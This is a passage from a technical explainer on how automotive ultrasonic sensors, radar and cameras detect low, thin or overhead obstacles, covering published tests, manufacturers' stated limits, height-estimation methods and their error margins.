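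The systems generally missed cones of 46 centimeters or less. Mazzae and Garrott put the limit at 71 centimeters for a majority of the systems, but both figures may well describe the same results, since the next size of cone above 46 centimeters was 71 centimeters. Yet every system detected a plastic parking curb only 9 centimeters high from at least one position between 0.9 and 2.1 meters away. The curb lay parallel to the bumper with its long face toward the sensors, while a cone's sloping side probably reflected much of the sound upward. A minimum detectable height is therefore of little use without the object's shape and distance.

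NHTSA also calculated the highest speed at which a driver could stop for the three-year-old after the warning, which ranged from 1.4 to 6.8 km/h. Only the Navigator's limit was above the speed at which the vehicle rolled backward by itself in reverse gear. Automatic braking would remove the driver's reaction time. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car moving at 6.6 km/h could stop within 1.2 meters, the shortest detection range. Faster braking still wouldn't help a child standing in one of the holes in the sensors' coverage.

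Around the same time, Glazduri measured detection height more closely for Transport Canada in *An Investigation of the Potential Safety Benefits of Vehicle Backup Proximity Sensors*. The study tested six ultrasonic systems by placing tubes 5 to 95 centimeters tall behind the vehicles to find the lower edge of each detection area. In five of the six, that edge was 45 to 65 centimeters above the ground. On most of the factory-fitted systems, it stayed near bumper height along the full length of the detection area, whereas a beam with a 30° half-angle would reach the ground within about a meter.

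Some of this gap may be physical, since a short, narrow tube below the sensor returns a weak echo. But Glazduri attributes it mainly to the manufacturers' choice to limit detection distance and height to avoid nuisance alarms. Glazduri thinks the one system that could detect objects close to the ground would very likely also produce more false alarms from curbs. The angle on a data sheet is therefore the most a sensor could cover, and the software's thresholds determine how much of that the car uses.

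In the Canadian tests, five of the six systems also missed a 1-meter-tall tube in at least one of the 15-centimeter squares closest to the bumper, which fits the minimum distance set by the ringing membrane. A coating of dust and water barely changed the size of the detection areas, but it slowed one system's response by 25%.

Both studies show how these sensors fail, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate of a car sold in 2026, because the systems they tested only warned the driver and used hardware and software that are long out of date. The rear-braking rating that NHTSA proposed this year would provide more relevant results for pedestrians, though not for curbs or docks.

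### The limits that carmakers state

Current owner's manuals describe many of the same failures. Tesla's *Park Assist* warns that the feature may not work correctly for objects lower than about 20 centimeters, such as a curb, and that a low object can move into a blind spot after the car has detected it. The 15-centimeter curb in the table is below that limit. The same manual also covers cars that park with cameras, and Tesla has dropped ultrasonic sensors from its new cars, so the 20-centimeter limit isn't specific to ultrasonic sensors.

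Mazda's *Ultrasonic Sensors* states that the sensors don't detect objects directly beneath the bumper and may suddenly stop detecting a low object as the car approaches it. Volvo Cars warns that with chains, thin glossy poles and low barriers, the pulsing tone may stop unexpectedly instead of becoming constant. A driver could easily mistake that silence for a clear path. The warning suggests that the car's parking aid doesn't reliably keep track of an obstacle after losing its echo.

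Mazda lists objects that are tall and wide at the top as examples of obstacles above the beam. Volvo Cars' *Parking sensor detection and limitations* explains that sensors low on the bumper can miss gates and barriers whose supports are outside the detection area. A gate arm's post may return a good echo, but if the post is 3 meters to the side, that echo won't warn the car about the arm in front of it.

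The distances in the manuals are also much shorter than those on the data sheets. AUMOVIO lists a maximum range of 5.5 meters for a pole, while Mazda gives detection ranges of about 60 centimeters to 2 meters, depending on the sensor's position and the car's equipment. A 60-centimeter range is too short to stop from 5 km/h under the assumptions used here, but it is still useful to a driver creeping into a parking space.

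Volvo Cars warns that outside noise from horns, wet tires, air brakes and motorcycle exhausts can cause false alarms, while Mazda warns that similar sounds can stop the sensors from detecting an object. Both effects are plausible, because a short burst can resemble an echo and steady noise raises the detection threshold. Ice and mud on the membrane are easier to handle because many sensors can detect when they are covered, though Volvo Cars cautions that the car can't always identify a blocked sensor.

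Manuals are limited evidence because they list what might go wrong but not how often, and carmakers have a legal interest in making the list long. Tesla states in its manual that Park Assist doesn't detect children or pedestrians, surely to avoid promising anything rather than because tests showed it. The warnings about low objects are more informative because they describe a particular sequence, in which the car detects a curb and then loses it, as expected from the geometry.

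### Estimating height from the shape of an echo

If software could infer an object's height from the echo, a car could ignore a low bump and stop for a bollard. The Valeo classifier with the four height classes is the best-documented attempt. Pöpperl and colleagues recorded 21,600 echoes for it with one ordinary car sensor. The objects, which included curbs, tubes and walls, were 0.5 to 2.5 meters away on asphalt, gravel and grass, in wet and dry conditions at 5 to 25 °C.

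For each pulse they recorded 30 milliseconds of the sensor's voltage and reduced the resulting 3,300 data points to 196. Each point kept the signal's strength and its phase, meaning where the wave was in its cycle. They arranged the points as a 14-by-14 image, with two color channels to carry this information, and trained a type of neural network designed for images. The network processed each echo in less than 0.2 milliseconds on a laptop graphics processor, a small fraction of the recording time.

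Pöpperl and colleagues selected 4,800 of the echoes, with an equal number from each height class, shuffled them, and set aside 960 for testing. The network classified 99.6% of these correctly. In all four errors, it placed an object under 10 centimeters in the 30-to-50-centimeter class, so a car would have stopped for something it could have driven over. Without the phase, accuracy fell to 90.6%, or about 90 errors in 960. That lower accuracy may be closer to what a car could achieve with existing hardware, because the researchers note that car sensors usually don't supply the phase.

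The 99.6% is probably too optimistic for a moving car. The researchers placed the objects by hand in static scenes, then shuffled individual echoes before dividing them into training data and data used to check the network. They don't mention keeping echoes from the same scene together, so nearly identical echoes of the same object could have ended up in both sets. That would have made the task easier than classifying a curb that wasn't in the training data. Motion would also alter the phase. At 5 km/h, the Doppler shift changes the echo's frequency by about 400 Hz, which is noticeable for a pulse with a bandwidth of only 3,000 Hz.

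The check also included too few echoes to establish that dangerous errors are rare. Of the 480 echoes from objects taller than 30 centimeters, the network classified none as coming from something a car could drive over. But zero errors in 480 independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate as high as about 1 in 160. If many of the echoes came from the same few objects, the uncertainty is larger. Pöpperl and colleagues suggest confirming each result with a second echo, which would help against random noise. It would help much less if an object's shape caused the error, because the second echo would probably produce the same error.

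In *Object Classification in Automotive Ultrasonic Sensing Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (2023), Eisele, Gerlach and colleagues recorded echoes in a sound-damped chamber and on an asphalt parking lot. They trained a network to recognize seven types of object and predict whether a car could drive over them. Bosch advertises AI-based height classification on its product page *Ultrasonic sensor*, and Valeo advertises improved classification of height and object type on *Car Ultrasonic Sensors*. Neither page gives an error rate, so a buyer should ask for one, measured from a moving car on objects absent from the training data.

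Even a good classifier would need an echo. It could label a curb correctly at 1.5 meters, and the software could store that label with the curb's position before the curb drops out of the beam. But the classifier couldn't label a dock edge that was too high to return a usable echo.

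## Radar: telling a stopped car from a bridge or a steel plate

Ultrasonic sensors detect obstacles up to a few meters away. Radar can detect them at well over 100 meters and also measures how fast they are approaching. At that distance, a stopped car, a bridge and a steel plate can all return a strong echo from straight ahead, but the vehicle has to brake only for the stopped car. Telling them apart requires measuring their heights, which most automotive radars do poorly or not at all.

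### How radar measures distance, speed and angle

A frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar sends out chirps, which are upward sweeps in frequency that each last a few tens of microseconds. The outgoing frequency keeps rising while the signal travels to an object and back, so the difference between the outgoing frequency and the echo's frequency gives the distance. Kabuli and Foster (2025), in *Automotive Elevation Mapping with Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar*, used a radar whose frequency rose by 30 MHz per microsecond. An echo from an object 30 meters away takes 0.2 microseconds to return, so it arrives 6 MHz below the outgoing signal.

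To measure speed, the radar sends hundreds of chirps one after another. If they are 64 microseconds apart, an object approaching at 1 m/s comes only 0.06 millimeters closer between chirps. The frequency gap barely changes, but the phase of the echo shifts by 12°, and the rate of this shift gives the speed. To find the angle, software compares the phase at several antennas in a row, because an echo from the left reaches the left end of the row slightly earlier than the right end.

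How well the radar can separate two objects depends on three quantities:

```
distance resolution = c / (2B)
speed resolution    = λ / (2T)
angular resolution  ≈ λ / D      (in radians)
```

Here *c* is the speed of light, *B* the range of frequencies in the chirp, *λ* the wavelength, *T* the duration of the whole measurement, and *D* the width of the antenna array. At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 millimeters. Kabuli and Foster's chirp covered 820 MHz, which gives a distance resolution of 18 centimeters. A 20-millisecond measurement gives a speed resolution of about 0.1 m/s.

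Angular resolution is harder to improve because it requires a wider antenna array. A resolution of one degree, or 0.0175 radians, takes an array about 22 centimeters wide. Using several transmitters can make a small array act like a wider one. Three transmitters and four receivers make 12 pairs, and in a suitable layout each pair acts as one antenna in a larger "virtual" array. *D* is then the width of the virtual array.

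The rule somewhat underestimates beam width. Schneider and Wenger (2003), in *High resolution radar for automobile applications*, described a DaimlerChrysler prototype with an antenna unit 24 centimeters wide. Its beam was 1.5° wide, while the rule gives 0.9°. Some algorithms can separate objects more finely than the rule allows, but they need a lot of computation and do worse with few measurements, according to Vijayaraghavan (2022) in *3-D Target Classification in Short Range Radar Applications*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. A car that must react quickly has little time to collect measurements and process them.

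### Why a single row of antennas cannot measure height

An object straight ahead is equally far from the left and right ends of a horizontal row of antennas. If the object rises by 5 meters, both distances grow by the same amount, so the phase difference stays at zero. For two antennas a distance *s* apart, the general formula is:

```
phase difference = (2π·s / λ) · sin(azimuth) · cos(elevation)
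```

A sign 5 meters up and 93 meters away is 2.8° above a bumper radar. The cosine of 2.8° is 0.999, so the phase difference is practically the same as for a car underneath the sign. *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that a radar needs at least two receiving antennas at different heights to measure elevation directly.

Designers chose the single row deliberately. Schneider and Wenger argued that a radar needs no elevation resolution because distance and azimuth contain the essential information about traffic. They also argued that a wide, flat antenna fits well into the front of a car. This design works for following a moving car on a highway. According to Kabuli and Foster, most automotive radars still favor azimuth over elevation.

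### The stationary-object filter

A moving car stands out from its surroundings by its speed. Stationary objects don't stand out from each other, because the radar measures the same approach speed for all of them, apart from a small effect of their direction:

```
approach speed = v · cos(azimuth) · cos(elevation)
```

When a car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a stopped car, a bridge and a steel plate straight ahead all approach it at almost exactly 30 m/s, so its radar can separate them only by distance and azimuth. At 93 meters, a radar with 1° of azimuth resolution merges everything stationary within a strip 1.6 meters wide, from the road surface to the bridge above it.

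Software can use the same formula to remove echoes from stationary objects. Texas Instruments' *Dynamic Clutter Removal* (2024) describes how a demonstration design for blind-spot radar does this. The software assumes that echoes from the road just behind the car come from stationary objects, and uses them to estimate the car's speed and the sensor's angle. It then calculates the approach speed that a stationary object would have in each direction, deletes every echo close to that speed, and passes the rest to the software that tracks vehicles.

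Filtering out stationary objects does little harm in a blind-spot warning, since the driver needs to know about overtaking cars rather than guard rails. A forward-facing radar that filtered them out would discard a stopped car along with the bridge. If the filter keeps objects that the radar has already tracked as moving, it retains a car that brakes to a halt ahead, but not one that was stationary when it came into view.

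Scholtes and Eckstein found this weakness described in owner's manuals of the time. According to Volvo's manual, its adaptive cruise control could not detect slow or stationary vehicles. Tesla warned of trouble with stationary vehicles, especially above 80 km/h and when a car ahead moves out of the lane and reveals one.

Keeping the stationary echoes leads to phantom braking instead. Scholtes and Eckstein cite recordings by comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, of ten automatic braking events in which the driver didn't intervene. Overhead structures triggered two of them. The company's drives included two unnecessary brakings for objects on the road, a metal plate and a plastic container.

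Waiting for a clearer measurement does not work at highway speed. If a car traveling at 108 km/h ignores the echo from a stopped car until it is 30 meters away, then takes half a second to begin braking at 6 m/s², it hits the stopped car at 97 km/h.

A better compromise is to slow down gently while the object is unidentified. If the car starts braking at 1.5 m/s² when the object is 160 meters away, it has slowed to 95 km/h when the object is 93 meters away. It then needs 71 meters to stop, which leaves about 0.8 seconds more to identify the object. But the car would also slow down for many bridges. A map of known bridges could prevent most of this unnecessary braking, but the software can't ignore every echo from a mapped bridge, because traffic also stops under bridges.

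Reflections off the road help in one of the hardest cases, when a truck hides the car ahead of it. In Schneider and Wenger's tests, radar waves passed beneath a truck and revealed a car in front of it. The radar could therefore start tracking a hidden car while it is still moving. If the car then stops, the filter would keep it, even before the truck changes lanes.

### Weak echoes from low objects

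A radar that keeps every stationary echo can still miss an object that returns too little energy. An object's radar cross-section measures how strongly it reflects, expressed as an area that depends on its size, material, shape and angle. Echo power is proportional to this area and falls with the fourth power of distance. A typical cruise-control radar in Schneider and Wenger's comparison could detect a cross-section of 1 square meter at 150 meters. By the fourth-power rule, the same radar would detect an object with a hundredth of that cross-section at only 47 meters, about half the distance needed to stop from 110 km/h.

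Many low obstacles return only a weak radar echo. Plastic and dry wood let much of the wave through, and a smooth surface can deflect it away from the car. Schneider and Wenger observed almost no direct echo from curbs running along the road, although even low curbs reflected the wave strongly forward. They could still locate a curb when a vehicle was driving near it, because the radar showed both the vehicle and its mirror image, with the curb halfway between them.

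Small size alone doesn't make an object undetectable. *Radar detection rate comparison through a mobile robot platform* (2020) tested a short-range and a long-range radar on objects of various shapes and sizes. Both radars detected one object less than half a meter high from relatively far away. Only a glass object and a small, thin, all-metal object caused problems.

The road can also weaken an echo. Some of the radar wave reaches an object directly and some bounces off the road first, and at a shallow angle the bounce turns the wave upside down. For an object very close to the road, the two paths are almost equal in length, so the waves nearly cancel. *FMCW Radar Height Estimation of Moving Vehicles by Analyzing Multipath Reflections* (Kohnert, Vogt and Stolle, 2023) gives a formula for this effect on a perfectly smooth, reflective road. In that formula, with a sensor half a meter high,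 a small reflector 2.5 centimeters above the road and 93 meters away returns about 3% of the power it would return without the road. At 15 centimeters, the same reflector returns 14 times the power it would without the road. The effect is weaker on a real road, but the car may well have to get closer before it can clearly detect a flat plate.

The detection threshold removes some weak echoes that are present in the raw data. *RadarOcc* (2024) uses the data from before this step and includes an example in which it handles weak reflectors that a 32-beam lidar misses. One example is weak evidence about the error rate. The raw data are also bulky, with about 65 million values in a single frame of K-Radar, the dataset used in *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026).

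### How height changes the signal

Radar can recover an obstacle's height in three main ways: comparing the direct wave with the one reflected from the road, measuring small differences in approach speed, and stacking antennas vertically. The table shows the size of the signal available to each method when the sensor is 0.5 meters high and the car is traveling at 30 m/s. The speed difference is relative to an object at the sensor's height. The last column gives the height of the antenna array that could separate the object from the road below it.

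| Object and distance | Difference between direct and reflected path | Difference in approach speed | Array height needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm object at 93 m | 1.6 mm | 0.0002 m/s | 2.4 m |
| 15 cm object at 30 m | 5 mm | 0.002 m/s | 78 cm |
| Trailer bed 1.2 m up, at 93 m | 13 mm | 0.0008 m/s | 30 cm |
| Trailer bed 1.2 m up, at 30 m | 40 mm | 0.008 m/s | 10 cm |
| Sign 5 m up, at 93 m | 54 mm | 0.04 m/s | 7 cm |
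| Sign 5 m up, at 30 m | 167 mm | 0.33 m/s | 2 cm |

All three methods can work for a high sign, at least once the car is close. None is practical for a 15-centimeter object at highway distance, because one would need a radar antenna 2.4 meters tall, which no car has room for, and the signals the other two rely on are tiny.

### Height from road reflections

The wave that bounces off the road travels as far as if it had gone to a mirror image of the object below the surface. For a sensor at height *h_s* and an object at height *h_t*, a distance *d* apart on a flat road:

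```
direct path    = √(d² + (h_s − h_t)²)
reflected path = √(d² + (h_s + h_t)²)
difference     ≈ 2 · h_s · h_t / d
```

At parking distances, the radar can try to detect the two paths as separate echoes. *A Novel Target-Height Estimation Approach Using Radar-Wave Multipath Propagation for Automotive Applications* (Laribi, Hahn and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a metal corner reflector 2 to 5 meters from a radar with a bandwidth of 3 GHz. When the reflector was 29 centimeters high and 4 meters away, the paths differed by 8 centimeters. The two echoes still merged in the ordinary spectrum, so the study used an algorithm called RELAX, which models the signal as a sum of a few pure tones.

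For the 29-centimeter reflector, the average error was 3 centimeters, with a maximum of 9 centimeters at 4.5 meters. The method was far less accurate for high objects nearby, where the approximation doesn't hold. For a reflector 1.44 meters up and 2 meters away, it underestimated the height by about 80 centimeters. Almost all the errors were underestimates. An underestimate makes little difference for a dock edge, which still counts as an obstacle, but it could make a curb seem low enough to drive over.

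*Height Estimation Methods for Object Detection in Automotive Radar Applications* (Musralina, Zwick and Harter, 2022) tests a reflection method that uses one antenna on a real curb 11 centimeters high, from 2 to 4 meters away. The average height estimates at the five distances ranged from 6.6 to 9.5 centimeters, which is up to 4.4 centimeters too low. Based on these averages, software with a 10-centimeter limit would have classified the curb as passable at all five distances.

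It is also doubtful that they measured the road reflection. At 2.5 meters, the geometry predicts a path difference of 2.6 centimeters, but the second echo they used was 38 centimeters behind the first. Their formula treats the square of the path difference as equal to the difference between the squared path lengths, which is much larger. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method works on curbs.

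At longer distances, the two echoes merge and software has to use their combined strength. As the car approaches, the direct and reflected waves alternately reinforce and cancel each other, so the echo fades in and out. Echoes from higher objects fade more often. Between 160 and 80 meters, with a sensor half a meter high, the echo from a sign 5 meters up goes through eight of these cycles. The echo from a stopped car goes through about one if it comes mainly from a point 60 centimeters up, and the echo from a 15-centimeter object goes through a quarter of a cycle.

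*Radar-interference-based bridge identification for collision avoidance systems* (2011) used this pattern to distinguish bridges from stationary obstacles in real traffic. Kohnert and colleagues measured its accuracy with a reflector on a pole at heights of up to 2.5 meters. They mounted a radar 1.3 meters up in a car and drove away from the pole, recording echoes at distances of 80 to 160 meters. The estimates were off by about 20 to 30 centimeters. That error hardly matters for a bridge, but it is larger than the 15-centimeter object.

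A car has less favorable geometry. Kohnert and colleagues' formula gives a height resolution of 86 centimeters for a bumper radar mounted half a meter high that observes an object from 160 to 93 meters away. The formula also assumes that a single point dominates the echo. A truck or a bridge has many reflecting points, and guard rails can reflect the signal along additional paths.

The phase at several antennas adds information that echo strength alone doesn't contain. *Height estimation for automotive MIMO radar with group-sparse reconstruction* (Simoni, Mateos-Núñez and colleagues, 2019) describes a method developed at the German research institute Fraunhofer FHR that combines an antenna array with a model of the road reflection. In simulations with one or two reflecting points between 10 centimeters and 1.35 meters high, the method detected the points more reliably than methods based on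 fading. The simulated car approached from 160 to 80 meters, and a detection counted only if it was within 5 centimeters of the true height. The method requires a flat road, because a crest or dip changes the reflected path. The researchers had not yet tested it on measured data.

### Height from the Doppler shift

An overhead sign is above the car's path, so the car approaches it slightly more slowly than an object straight ahead. If *v* is the car's speed and *θ* is the sign's elevation angle, the difference is *v*(1 − cos *θ*). At 30 m/s, this is 0.04 m/s when the sign is 93 meters away and 0.33 m/s at 30 meters. A 20-millisecond measurement has a resolution of 0.1 m/s, so it can separate the sign from a car below it at 30 meters but not at 93. A 55-millisecond measurement would be enough at 93 meters.

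The automated car must also know its own speed very accurately. Suppose a stopped car 93 meters ahead reflects the radar signal from the same height as the sensor, and the software overestimates the automated car's speed by 0.01 m/s, or 0.03%. It then calculates that the reflection came from 2.4 meters above the sensor, or 2.9 meters above the road, so the stopped car appears high enough to drive under.

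One millimeter of tire wear changes the speed calculated from wheel rotation by about 0.3%, ten times as much. Vijayaraghavan instead estimates the car's speed from the radar echoes and refines it over successive measurements. Azimuth errors also change the expected approach speed, especially in curves. For a sign 10° to the side, an error of 0.4° changes it as much as the sign's height does.

Laribi, Hahn and colleagues, in *A New Height-Estimation Method Using FMCW Radar Doppler Beam Sharpening*, tested the method on a factory gate with its lower edge 4.5 meters above the road. They drove toward it three times at 40 to 48 km/h and measured its height at distances from 64 meters down to 19. The typical (root mean square) errors were 0.80, 0.63 and 0.26 meters, but the abstract gives only the 0.26-meter result. The largest average error at any distance was 1.14 meters, at 61.5 meters.

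Even with that error, a high gate is still clearly passable, but the error would be far too large for a parking garage beam with 10 centimeters of clearance. The researchers suggest that vibration, acceleration or slopes may explain why the runs differed, and all three are common in ordinary driving. They also didn't test a stopped car under the gate, where a small speed error is most dangerous.

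### Height from stacked antennas

Two antennas at different heights receive an echo with a phase difference that depends on the object's elevation. If the antennas are half a wavelength apart, the difference is about 9° for the sign at 93 meters and zero for an object at the sensor's height. This method works when the car is stationary, and it doesn't require knowing the car's speed or a reflection from the road.

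But two antenna rows can't separate two echoes that have the same distance, speed and azimuth. If a car has stopped under a bridge, the radar measures one combined phase and may report one object at a height between the two. When the bridge's echo is stronger, that height could be well above the car's roof. Separating the echoes requires a taller array, but according to Simoni and colleagues, a radar typically has only 10 to 11 centimeters of space in each direction. An array 10 centimeters tall has a vertical resolution of 2.2°, which is 3.6 meters at a distance of 93 meters. That is just enough to separate a sign 5 meters up from a car below it, but not from the top of a tall truck.

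Kabuli and Foster obtained some of the most accurate published heights with only two antenna rows. They combined echoes recorded over 1 meter of movement, which acts like an antenna array 1 meter long and separates objects finely in azimuth. The phase difference between the two rows then gives each object's height. In a test chamber, they measured reflectors at heights of 5, 33 and 63 centimeters as 6.4, 33.9 and 62.8 centimeters high, respectively.

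Those errors are small enough to classify a curb, but the method is least useful straight ahead. Driving toward an object doesn't widen the array as seen from that object, so azimuth resolution improves mainly to the sides. Kabuli and Foster also discarded a persistent cluster of false points in front of the car, using limits of 2 meters and 15° either side of straight ahead. They kept their road tests below 32 km/h and tracked the car's position to within a fraction of a wavelength. The method therefore suits mapping curbs and parked cars beside the road better than deciding whether to brake on a highway.

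Musralina and colleagues used a simpler, stationary vertical array and measured the 11-centimeter curb with errors of up to 6.5 centimeters. Their estimates ranged from 4.6 to 14.8 centimeters, falling both below and above the 10-centimeter limit.

### Imaging radar in 2025 and 2026

Imaging radar extends the antenna array both horizontally and vertically. *A New Antenna Array and Signal Processing Concept* describes an early prototype that Stolz, Wolf and colleagues built at Bosch, with 4 transmitters and 16 receivers, which make 64 virtual channels. It produced enough points on a cyclist about 10 meters away to make out the wheels.

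More recent research has focused on applying neural networks to such data. Wu and colleagues describe 3D object detection as one of the most mature uses of imaging radar. But radar alone still generally performs worse than lidar at this task because its points are sparse, noisy and irregular, according to *ESAFusion* (2026). Detection scores also come mainly from cars, pedestrians and cyclists, so a high score doesn't show whether a network can tell a stopped car from the bridge above it.

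Some networks discard the elevation that the radar measured. K-Radar's data divide 30° of elevation into 37 steps, each about 1.3 meters high at a distance of 93 meters. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* keeps only the strongest value from all 37 and describes this as standard practice, on the grounds that the steps are coarse and traffic occupies a narrow band of heights. For a car under a bridge, however, this removes the benefit of the vertical array, because the weaker echo is lost. A designer who buys an imaging radar should check that the software uses elevation for stationary objects.

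Wu and colleagues describe two other networks that try to make up for sparse radar data. R2LDM learns from lidar to generate six to ten times as many points as the radar measured, while CORENet learns from lidar which measured points to keep. CORENet seems safer for obstacle detection because each of its points comes from a real echo with a measured speed. Generated points may instead reflect what was common in the training data, and so misrepresent a rare obstacle such as a chain across a road. Wu and colleagues also warn that a network may learn the quirks of one radar's processing, so a new sensor model or even a software update can require retesting.

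### Ghost targets and interference

Even a radar with better angular resolution can place real echoes in the wrong position. Schneider and Wenger regularly found mirrored vehicles on the far side of guard rails, metal fences and curbs. When a wave bounced twice between the car and a strong reflector, they also saw a false object at twice the distance and twice the speed. Software can check for that combination and delete the false object. Mirrored vehicles are harder to remove because they move like real vehicles.

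The road can reflect radar signals like a mirror, which made some of Kabuli and Foster's points appear to be underground. They removed these points by setting a minimum height. On a road that slopes down ahead, a fixed minimum could also remove a real object, so the minimum has to follow the measured road surface.

Other cars' radars cause interference. An echo weakens on the way out and again on the way back, while another radar's signal travels only one way. If both radars have the same power and antennas, a radar 93 meters away delivers about 100,000 times as much power as the echo from an object of 1 square meter at that distance. The interference matters only when the two signals overlap in frequency, but it then raises the noise and can hide weak echoes from low objects. Scholtes and Eckstein expect interference to increase as more cars carry several radars.

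Researchers at Graz University of Technology trained small neural networks to remove interference from radar signals. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports an F1 score of 89%, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, and describes this as nearly as good as detection without interference. Most of the remaining errors would therefore have other causes. However, a network that removes noise can also remove a faint echo.

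### Recognizing objects without measuring their height

Software can learn to recognize objects like the thin steel plate in the FMVSS 127 test by their radar echoes, though it can't recognize the plate by its height. *RADAR OBJECT CLASSIFICATION BASED ON RADAR CROSS-SECTION DATA* (patent abstract, reposted by longform.social, 2023) proposes classifying objects by how steady their echoes are. Manhole covers, storm drains and expansion joints can return a strong signal that varies little, while reflections off the road make the echoes of taller objects fade in and out.

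This method is again weak at long distances. A 15-centimeter object goes through only a quarter of a fading cycle between 160 and 80 meters, so its echo may also look fairly steady. It goes through nearly a whole cycle between 93 and 30 meters, but at 30 meters a car traveling at 108 km/h can no longer stop in time. A steady echo is therefore a reason to brake less hard, but not to ignore the object.

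Neural networks can use more features of the echo. For *DeepHybrid* (2022), a car drove toward parked cars, moving dummies and small metal objects on a test track and braked just before reaching them. The metal objects included a soda can and pieces short enough to fit between the wheels. The recordings covered 689 approaches to objects the car could drive over and 573 to cars. *Histogram-based Deep Learning for Automotive Radar* (2023) added recordings from public roads and a class for objects the car can drive under, such as bridges and street lights.

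Neither set of classes has an obvious place for a chain or a low bollard, and a network's confidence is not a reliable sign of whether an object is new to it. In *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021) tested radar classifiers on altered signals, changed conditions and unknown objects, and found them overconfident even when they were wrong. A car that drives on whenever its radar reports a passable object with high confidence could therefore hit an obstacle that was missing from the training data. According to *DeepReflecs* (2020), the radar classifiers of that time were poor enough that systems often needed a camera as well.

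## Cameras and lidar: what they add and what they miss

Cameras and lidar both resolve height much more finely than most automotive radars, so they can help tell a stopped car from the bridge above it. They have nearly opposite weaknesses with low and thin obstacles. A camera takes a dense image, but software has to infer distances from it. Lidar measures distances directly, but only along separate beams, so it can miss a small obstacle that fits between two of them.

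### How one image yields distance

There are two simple ways to calculate an object's distance from a single image:

```
from its size:                   Z = f · H / h
from where it touches the road:  Z = f · Y / y
```

Here *Z* is the distance, *f* the camera's focal length in pixels, *H* the object's real height and *h* its height in the image. *Y* is the camera's height above the road, and *y* is the number of pixels between the horizon and the point where the object touches the road.

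The size formula works for cars because a neural network can learn their usual height, but lost cargo has no usual size. The road-contact formula works for any object if the road is flat, the software has the camera's tilt angle, and the object touches the road.

MonoDepth, the network that relied mainly on road contact, was sensitive to the camera's tilt. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon cropped images at different heights to imitate tilts of up to 2 or 3 degrees. The network corrected for about 70% of the change. If a camera sits 1.4 meters above the road, braking tips it down by 1 degree, and the software corrects 70% of that, the remaining 0.3 degrees makes an object 93 meters away appear 143 meters away. At 23 meters, the same error adds only about 2 meters.

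The network also needed a clear lower edge to detect an object. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a refrigerator and a dog into road scenes, the network detected only flat road. When they added a dark shadow underneath each object, it detected the dog and the part of the refrigerator below the gap between its doors. It detected a plain black triangle, which resembles nothing on a road, without an added shadow. A gray block on gray asphalt could therefore be harder to detect than a more unusual object with more contrast.

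Newer networks can be much more accurate at short range. *Vision-based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Obstacle Avoidance Scenarios* (2025) compared three of them at 3, 5, 8 and 15 meters on a university campus. Depth Anything V2 was never off by more than 37 centimeters, while Monodepth2, a successor to MonoDepth, was off by 3.9 meters at the 8-meter distance. But the obstacles in that study were mainly parked vehicles, which are familiar and touch the road.

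### Obstacles that don't touch the road

When software can't find a point of contact, as with a chain, it may use the object's lower edge instead. The line of sight past that edge continues until it meets the road farther away, and the formula returns that longer distance:

```
estimated distance = Z · Y / (Y − u)
```

Here *u* is the height of the object's underside. With a windshield camera 1.4 meters up, a chain 60 centimeters above the road and 5 meters away appears 8.8 meters away. A dock edge 1.2 meters up at the same distance appears 35 meters away. If the edge is higher than the camera, as it would be for a rear camera 0.9 meters up, the line of sight never meets the road and the formula gives no distance.

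A trained network may not make the full error, because it can use the posts at the ends of the chain, the shadow under a trailer or the usual shape of a truck. But this depends on having learned from similar scenes, and loading docks are rare in ordinary driving data.

### Distance from motion or a second camera

Driving forward gives the software a second view, so it can estimate an object's distance even if the object doesn't touch the road. Suppose the camera has 3,840 pixels spread evenly over 120° and moves half a meter toward the chain. The chain shifts down the image by about 32 pixels, while a mark on the road that started at the same place in the image shifts by only 17. The larger shift means that the chain is closer than the road behind it.

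This doesn't help a car that hasn't moved since it was switched on. It also works poorly for an edge straight ahead at the camera's height, because the edge stays at the same height in the image as the car approaches. At long range the shift is tiny. After 10 meters of driving toward a 15-centimeter object 93 meters away, its top edge has moved only a third of a pixel relative to the road behind it.

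Two cameras side by side can measure distance without moving, but the error grows with the square of the distance:

```
distance error ≈ Z² · e / (f · B)
```

*B* is the spacing between the cameras, and *e* is the error in matching their images, in pixels. With cameras 30 centimeters apart and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the distance error is about 24 centimeters at 23 meters and about 4 meters at 93 meters. The distance to a level chain is especially hard to measure this way because the software matches the images along horizontal lines, and one stretch of chain looks much like the next.

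Matching errors can be far larger in practice. In *TruckDrive*, Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026) tested depth networks on highway recordings from a truck with cameras about 1.57 meters apart. At distances of 50 to 150 meters, the best stereo network had an average error of 8.3 meters, not much better than the best single-image network's 10.6 meters. These averages cover the whole scene, so errors for small obstacles may differ.

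### How many pixels a low obstacle fills

The camera with 3,840 pixels over 120° has 32 pixels per degree. A 15-centimeter-high object is about 3 pixels high at 93 meters, where it spans 0.09°, and about 12 pixels high at 23 meters, where it spans 0.37°. With a lens that keeps straight lines straight, more of the pixels cover the edges of the view, so the same object straight ahead at 93 meters is less than 2 pixels high.

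For comparison, *SynRailObs* (2025) tested four detection networks on railway obstacles. Their mean average precision, a score that rewards correct detections and penalizes false alarms, fell from around 70% within 15 meters to between 42% and 48% at 60 to 75 meters, where the obstacles were typically smaller than 20 pixels. Railway scenes differ from roads, and distant obstacles were rare in the training data, so 20 pixels isn't a fixed limit. To put 20 pixels on the 15-centimeter object at 93 meters, the 3,840-pixel camera would need its view narrowed to about 18°. A camera with that view could cover the road ahead but not parking.

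*Fisheye Camera and Ultrasonic Sensor Fusion* cites an older method that used several narrow stereo views to detect obstacles about 14 centimeters high from more than 100 meters away.

The software must also keep the pixels the camera provides. Ghilotti and colleagues report that limited computing power forced them to shrink 8-megapixel images by a factor of three. If that factor applies to both height and width, an object 3 pixels tall becomes 1 pixel tall. A buyer should therefore ask what resolution reaches the detection network, because the camera's data sheet gives only the sensor's resolution.

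### Darkness, glare, dirt and the hood

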